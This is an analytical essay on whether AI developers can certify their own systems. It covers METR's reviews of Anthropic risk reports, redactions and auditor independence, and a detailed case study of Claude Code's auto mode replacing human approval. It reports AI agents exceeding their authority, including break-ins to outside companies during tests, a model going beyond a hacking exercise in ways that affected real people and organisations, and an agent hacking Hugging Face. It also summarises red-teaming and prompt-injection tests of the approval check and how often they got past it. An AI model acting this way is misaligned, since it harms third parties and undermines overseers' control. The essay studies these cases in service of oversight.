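In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, its questions were badly framed, and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could automate it fully.

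METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since, including its own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR had been less critical two months earlier, when it judged the evidence in another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the same model, to be generally clear (METR, 2026).

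Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the models it had in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

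A judgment based on a model's limitations becomes less reliable as models become more capable. The doubts about monitoring also matter for human oversight, because a developer that stops asking people to approve an agent's actions will usually say that it is monitoring the agent instead. In this case, the public had reason to have more confidence in the monitoring than the reviewers did.

In the August report, Anthropic also told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at that factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

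METR had access to the private version of the report, in which Anthropic expressed less certainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

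The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the doubt about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, so it is hard to say whether it was above or below two. A range that wide gives whoever writes a report a lot of freedom in how to describe it.

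### What METR could see and publish

METR needed Anthropic's permission to do this work. For the November assessment, Anthropic shared internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR question its researchers, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The October reviewers worked only from the internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto that review but did neither.

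METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November 2026 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

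A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refuses to give the committee the unredacted report, but accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify and calls it a trade-off.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions could be good, because publishing how to speed up AI research might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. Drug companies have secrets too, but the FDA sees the patient records behind their trials, whereas no public authority has to see the evidence in this case before the public can rely on the verdict.

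Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of these people, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR also helped Karnofsky develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, so it has been reviewing a system it had a part in designing.

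People also move between the two organisations. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announces a move to METR and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. A former employee may be friendlier to old colleagues, but also knows better where to look for problems.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and choice of words, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, though Anthropic has since given up some control. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which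 testers with close access attacked the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both.

Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review the August risk report, with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model may have caught mistakes that people missed, but it is hardly independent, because Anthropic trained it and the report was partly about the model's own safety.

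### Verdicts that went against the developer

Developers sometimes decide doubtful cases against their own interests. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company looking only for an excuse to carry on without the safeguards could have waited for that evidence, since the filters sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers, and many teams had to help build and run them.

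The safeguards did not always work as intended. Anthropic later disclosed in its August report that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while the bioweapon filters were off. In the same report, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment after incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic several times concedes a point against its argument and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

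On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations put the model over the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). No one outside the company forced it to disclose the finding. OpenAI lost development time to the pause but still planned to release Astra widely, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #181*.

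Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. By then the public knew that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) gives the hack as background to the decision. This slowdown is weaker evidence of good judgement because OpenAI was responding to a failure that had already happened.

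Both decisions count against the view that a developer will never put safety ahead of speed. Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. Pausing parts of one model's development doesn't really test that prediction.

Developers have also voluntarily reported their own systems' failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how it later found a fourth case. The first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which the model might have had internet access, but missed one set of records. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material to send to METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

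A misconfigured test caused all four break-ins. Anthropic's model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access. This looks like an ordinary mistake, with no sign that financial interest caused it. But the fourth case was discovered because an outsider was about to look at the records, which suggests that outside review can improve a company's own checking before the reviewer has read anything.

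Outside evaluators sometimes find a problem before the developer does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and reported on 4 August that the model had gone beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had turned off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence of what ordinary customers would see.

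Anthropic reported the facts of its models' break-ins, but its first explanation of them favored the company. It wrote to Congress that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled it better.

In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR published its assessment on November 5. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

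Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once less depended on the answer, and its warning to investors fits the prediction. Crossing such a threshold could have implied a pause under the old policy, while under version 3 it mainly makes an external review more likely. But Anthropic also gave the warning in the same week that METR published, and in a document that cannot legally mislead investors. Any of these could explain why its wording changed from "not yet" in August to "imminently" in November.

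### A small and lopsided sample

Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because it publishes the most. METR can find a miscounted survey answer only if the company shares the survey. OpenAI, Google and Meta also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents that developers use internally, but nobody has published comparably detailed reviews of their risk assessments. Comparing developers by their number of known mistakes would therefore make the most open one look the worst.

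For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All three were among the four companies that had not returned the survey, so the grades may partly measure willingness to answer questions. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

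The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concern about that risk. But anyone can compare the old and new policies, and Karnofsky agrees about what Anthropic changed. Similar changes at four companies are better evidence of a common pressure than any one dispute over wording.

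METR thought each time that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, so its agreement with Anthropic can't show whether Anthropic would have admitted a high risk. Of the two imaginary developers from the start, one approves 60 of every 100 unsafe agents and the other only five, but they will have equally good records if every agent they assess happens to be safe.

An outside body could test a developer's safety team by training some models to misbehave in secret, mixing them with ordinary ones, and seeing how many of the misbehaving models the team approved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which suggests that something like this is practical. An outsider would have to choose the models and count the approvals.

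## A case in detail: automatic approval as the default in a coding agent

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking many users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to approve each action. This decision concerned everyday work, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concern catastrophes that haven't happened. Anthropic also published its evidence, so outsiders can follow how it got from its motive for loosening this control to its decision.

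### What Anthropic changed

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative to having users approve each action. It calls such approval "a safe default" but notes that it keeps people from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions in the user's place, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or prompts the user.

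According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another setting kept it, and anyone could use a keyboard shortcut to go back to approving actions. But Vonk points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about the setting. New users, who had been the least likely to turn approvals off, now started without them.

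On 26 August, Anthropic added an option to approval requests that lets users still in manual mode switch to auto mode with one keystroke. Enterprise customers and those paying by use at first had to opt in to auto mode, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the default in newer versions on every plan. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The figures it has published to support the change all come from Claude Code. They may not apply well to office work, because a sent email can't be undone the way a bad code edit usually can.

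Anthropic handled an earlier loosening of user oversight much worse. On 1 July, it released a version of Claude Code that asked the user a question and carried on if they didn't answer within 60 seconds. In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) found no mention of this change in the release notes, using a timeline that Claude largely compiled. Users complained within hours, and Anthropic reversed the change on 3 July. Users could object quickly because they saw the agent carry on without them. They depend much more on what the developer publishes about an automated check, because they can't see how often it misses something dangerous.

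### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The 25% figure may overstate the benefit, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt auto mode, but it helps Anthropic sell the product either way.

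At first, the new default was only indirectly linked to revenue. Anthropic introduced it for subscribers, who don't automatically pay more when the agent works for another hour, and stopped charging them for the computing that the automated check uses. Still, a subscriber whose agent works all night is more likely to need a bigger plan, and Anthropic later extended the default to customers who pay by use.

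### The planted commands

Anthropic's main evidence is a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research firm. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

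Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and let through only six that they refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Keeping these testers' approvals in addition to the automated check would therefore have added almost nothing.

Anthropic attributes the testers' poor performance largely to habit. That can't be the main reason, because they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much time to form a habit. Habit can explain why that rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared, since the project wasn't theirs and they knew they were in a study. A programmer has more reason to stop and read a command that would delete their own employer's database.

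Anthropic also points out that real users approve 97% of requests. Many users probably approve requests without reading them, but if nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they resemble the ones that agents attempt in real work. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This second gap is probably minor, because Anthropic reported in March, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff.

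### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

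These sessions complement the study because they involved real projects. But users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people were better than auto mode at preventing it. Auto mode was also still optional, so its users may have been more experienced. On the other hand, agents in auto mode probably did more work per session, which gave them more chances to cause harm.

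The percentages also leave out how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. The table uses invented numbers of sessions with Anthropic's two percentages:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged for review | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with such harm | 63 | 72 |

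In this example, auto mode looks more than twice as safe among flagged sessions but causes slightly more harm overall. This could happen only if the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. There is no particular reason to think they did, but Anthropic could rule it out by publishing two more numbers.

### What outsiders found

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode and suggesting improvements. The share of attacks that the check missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot to develop the company's testing method. The work seems to have improved the check, but it didn't compare auto mode with human approval.

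The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to trick agents with malicious instructions hidden in material they read. None of its 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against an OpenAI model in a similar mode. But when Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models with no approval check, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. Because the models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, the test was a poor measure of what auto mode added.

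In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. It let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic had reported 17% in March, based on 52 real cases, so the true rate for cases like those could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues say the two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were so different. Their test also came four months before the new default, and it scored the check against correct answers, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

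The software developer Simon Willison is convinced that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks (Willison, 2026). Less than two weeks after the new default took effect, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that Rehberger said got past auto mode 80% of the time (Willison, 2026).

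At least one competitor has been more cautious. OpenAI at one point withheld its own version of auto mode from its most powerful GPT-5.6 model as an extra precaution, according to Hall (2026), who covered the switch in *PSA* on the day it took effect.

### The comparison Anthropic didn't make

Anthropic compared auto mode with how a typical user clicks through approval requests. This is reasonable, because auto mode replaced that system. But the company could also have kept the automated check and asked people to approve a few important actions. None of its published tests covers this option.

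Its own figures suggest that people pay more attention when a request is worth their time. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. But users may reject a plan because it misses the point, so the 39% doesn't prove that they would spot a dangerous command. Even early in a session, testers in the study caught only about one dangerous command in six, which is some reason to doubt it, although nothing marked those requests as more important than the others.

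Several customers that Anthropic presents as success stories already combine the two kinds of check. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-car company Nuro, built a tool that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Zhou now writes all code in auto mode but still personally checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll company Gusto, approves each action by hand when the agent works on live systems. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are only three people, and Anthropic chose whom to feature, but all three kept human approval where a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect others.

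In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves, but under the new default they have to remember to switch modes first. As a minimal safeguard, no mode in Claude Code automatically approves a recognised command to delete critical folders. Extending that safeguard to more actions would bring it much closer to what these customers built.

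### Why the decision may still have been right

If human approval had already become a formality, replacing it could make Claude Code both safer and more profitable. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting with all approval checks switched off. Almost half of active terminal users had also written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so the new default tightened oversight for users who had relied on them, though it loosened oversight for users who had been reading every request.

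Anthropic also accepts the risk itself, because auto mode is the default for its own staff. It says the check once stopped Claude from shutting down processes and deleting jobs, which would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of the company's chips. A company that considered auto mode unsafe would be unlikely to trust it with such work. But Anthropic's staff know the agent unusually well and can get help quickly, so they may be safer with it than the average customer.

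Anthropic also published figures that leave it open to criticism. They show that the testers did badly from the start and that the resistance to hidden instructions came mostly from the models. A company that only wanted a favourable headline could have left them out. Even so, Anthropic chose what to measure, and its conclusion that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure depends on that choice.

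### What would have settled it

Anthropic could have answered most of these objections by randomly assigning users to different defaults. One group would approve each action, a second would use auto mode, and a third would use auto mode but still approve a short list of actions, such as deletions, payments and messages to other people. Everyone would work on their own projects and could still change the setting. Outside reviewers would then judge whether the agent had done serious harm, without knowing which group each session came from.

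The trial would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If it occurs in one manual session in 1,000, the researchers would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that another default halves this rate. That is too many to review by hand, but they could use software to find suspicious sessions and check a random sample of the rest. The software would have to search all three groups in the same way and catch harm that users hadn't noticed. Anthropic has already analysed millions of interactions with its agents, so finding enough sessions should not be difficult.

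The company was already introducing the new default in stages, ordered by subscription plan. If it had instead switched a random half of eligible users on 14 August and the other half a month later, it could have compared auto mode with manual approval while delaying the rollout only briefly. It would still have needed the third group to test whether a few well-placed human checks work better than either.

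## Whether anyone else could judge better, and what safeguards inside a company can do

Only Anthropic could have run the trial that would have settled whether Claude Code needs human approval, because nobody else has the users and records. The main defence of self-certification is that developers also know their own systems, so even with a bias they may judge an agent better than a neutral outsider who doesn't understand it.

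### Why the developer might be the best judge

A developer has watched its model through training and seen earlier versions fail. It can search the records of real sessions, which customers would not want strangers to read. It can also judge more quickly than an outside reviewer. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that models receive small updates almost every week, so an outside review that took two months would describe a version about eight updates out of date. Few people outside the companies know how to test the most capable models.

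Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues that only the developer could take primary responsibility for certain tasks, such as making a model resist manipulation or watching for illicit use. Ball also expects a central government regulator to adapt too slowly. Ball would still have private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, check whether a developer met a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would get some protection from lawsuits.

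Ball wrote this as a fellow of Fathom, which promotes laws creating such bodies. Still, developers' expertise is a better reason to let them do the technical work than to let them decide whether their own systems are trustworthy.

### When a biased estimate is good enough

Suppose an agent may work without approvals if it makes no more than 100 serious errors in 10,000 tasks. The developer's estimates of this number are 30 too low on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. An outsider with little access makes unbiased estimates, but their standard deviation is about 50. The developer is typically off by √(30² + 10²), or about 32, so its estimate is usually closer to the truth. It would remain more accurate than the outsider until its bias reached about 49.

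Being closer on average does not always lead to better decisions, however. The table shows how often each would approve three different agents, assuming that the random errors follow a bell curve:

| True errors per 10,000 tasks | Should it pass? | Developer approves | Outsider approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Almost always | 79% |
| 120 | No | 84% | 34% |
| 180 | No | Almost never | 5% |

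The developer is much worse at judging an agent just over the limit than one that is clearly safe or clearly dangerous. This is a serious weakness because people least need an expert's help with the clear cases.

A customer who knew the size of the bias could correct for it by accepting only estimates below 70. The agent with 120 errors would then pass about 2% of the time, and the safe one would almost always pass, so the biased expert would beat the outsider in every row. But suppose half of all developers have no bias, half understate errors by 60, and the customer can't tell them apart. Adding 30 to every estimate would leave a typical error of about 32, three times as large as if the customer knew each developer's bias. A developer that expects customers to add 30 also has a reason to understate by more.

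Outsiders can therefore use a biased verdict well only if somebody has measured the bias, as researchers did for the German banks. Customers of AI developers usually have no such measurement.

### Auditors and governments have interests too

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays wants to be hired again, and the Gujarat trial showed how much this incentive can distort an auditor's report. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it.

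It can be hard to decide which financial ties are significant. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company or depend on it financially, and names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture is so large that it could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, though a small evaluator might not. But the people at Accenture who sell Claude would still prefer a favorable report.

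Governments don't need the developer's fees, but they buy its products. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In that dispute, the government wanted less human oversight than the developer did. A government that fears another state will overtake it also has a reason to approve a model early, much like a company that fears a competitor.

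The power to block a model can also be misused, so Anthropic wants governments to have it, but with safeguards. The company has an interest in such limits, but the unexplained withdrawal of its models in June 2026 makes the request reasonable.

Because these parties want different things, a verdict they all accept is more credible than the developer's alone, but not by much if they all have reasons to approve. An auditor hoping for repeat business and a government eager to use the model might both approve an agent whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

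### How far access can close the gap

Part of the developer's advantage in judging its own system comes from denying outsiders access. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to examine a model's internals, its training and the company's records of its decisions, and to interview staff. A few auditors could see the most sensitive material on site, under strict confidentiality. Companies already share secrets in similar ways with financial auditors and potential buyers.

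To address the problem of speed, they also propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those no longer hold. For example, if an auditor approved an agent on the assumption that people confirm its payments, the approval would end when the developer removed that confirmation.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. For now, even well-informed auditors have to trust much of what the company tells them. Several contributors to the paper also work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they too have an interest in its recommendations.

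Testers in METR's exercises found new weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring once they had close access, which is some evidence that outsiders lack access more than skill. However, finding a weakness is easier than estimating how often an agent will fail. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) points to doubts about the science of outside evaluation as well as its independence.

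### Safety officers and their pay

If the company keeps the decision to certify its own system, it can at least give that decision to someone who does not report to the people launching the product. An approval step may cause a product head to miss a sales target, so an officer who depends on that product head for promotion is in a poor position to insist on keeping the step.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive share the final say on risk assessments. In October 2024, the company gave the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A product manager would struggle to pressure a co-founder, but a co-founder also has a large stake in the company. The stricter safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 went through this process, though outsiders can't tell whether the officer made any difference.

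OpenAI provides a clearer case of internal objections changing a decision. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistent agents, so the company was holding back something it could have sold. But it announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet the president, when it also had political reasons to look careful. It is unclear who had the final say.

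A company could also stop rewarding its assessors for launches. Ending bonuses for shipping on time is simple, but shares are a bigger problem. If an assessor holds $2 million in shares and a launch raises the price by 2%, they gain $40,000 by approving it, even without a bonus. Making staff keep their shares for several years would help a little, because they would lose money if a hidden failure came out later.

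The leading American developers all appear to pay safety staff partly in shares, so there is no known example of how staff without shares would decide. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, but they don't assess its models. In one experiment, advisers on a fixed fee still favoured their own clients, which suggests that changing staff pay would not be enough by itself.

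### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

A board committee can overrule executives, which a safety officer usually can't. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined that autumn to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, and there seems to be no publicly known instance since. The power might still work if executives hold back models that they expect the committee to reject, but outsiders couldn't tell such a committee from one that approves everything.

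The committee is not entirely free of OpenAI's commercial interests either. The foundation held about 26% of the company after its restructuring in 2025, so it has more to spend on charity when OpenAI does well. The agreement could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

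Anthropic created its trust to address a gap in company law. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, directors of a public benefit corporation may balance the public interest against profit, but they are not directly accountable to the public for how they do it. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. If the trustees thought the company was dropping safeguards recklessly, they could replace those directors, and the new board could replace the chief executive. This power is a serious threat, but it is far too slow and drastic to settle a dispute over one agent's approval step.

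Anthropic's October 2026 S-1 shows how limited the trust's power is. The trust generally has no vote on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Once Anthropic goes public, a company formed by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on those matters. The co-founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to keep in check. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

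This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside investors who might want it to drop safeguards faster. Fortune reported in June, before the filing became public, that a supermajority of investors could end the trust's role. But founder control protects the public only if the founders judge well, and they have more money at stake than almost anyone.

AI Lab Watch's earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. That still seems true. The trust has appointed directors, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but there is no public case of it changing a decision about a model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

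### Whistleblowers and rules fixed in advance

When officers and committees fail, employees may be the only people who know. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who assess the most serious risks and report them, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The protection covers reports of catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, so it would probably not extend to an engineer who thinks the company has dropped an approval step for office work too early.

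Speaking out has changed how OpenAI behaves. In May 2024, the public learned that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI gave up the practice within days, but it did so because the story reached the press, and the change affected its contracts rather than its assessment of any model. A safe channel for reporting concerns is not much use if the people who receive the reports want to launch. At Boeing, an employee raised the right concerns internally and colleagues dismissed them.

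Criteria that a company sets in advance have a better record. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and is its official framework under California law. OpenAI had already set a threshold when test results led it to pause parts of Astra's development in August 2026. Without that threshold, the results would have been easier to explain away.

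xAI had also set a numerical limit in advance, and then decided that it didn't apply to a coding model. A limit works much better if the people who want to launch are not the ones who decide what it covers. OpenAI could give that job to its Safety and Security Committee and publish the committee's rulings, which would also show whether the committee ever says no.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

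Embedded evaluators are meant to have most of an insider's knowledge but no shares in the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can also check whether the company's monitoring covers all the agents its staff use.

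Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. The next month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The table draws on the descriptions in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable limit |
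|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers a single training run at first |
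| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages. This is a serious limit, because an evaluator may learn which test to distrust from an employee's passing remark. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to talk to staff it hasn't already approved.

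Transluce, a non-profit, agrees that its access is not like an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most damaging term, since Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full findings, so the public again has to rely on a committee whose decisions it can't see.

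Some of the other terms are good. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, regards the right to explain such limits as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an evaluator says which claims it couldn't check, readers at least know that those claims still rest on the developer's word.

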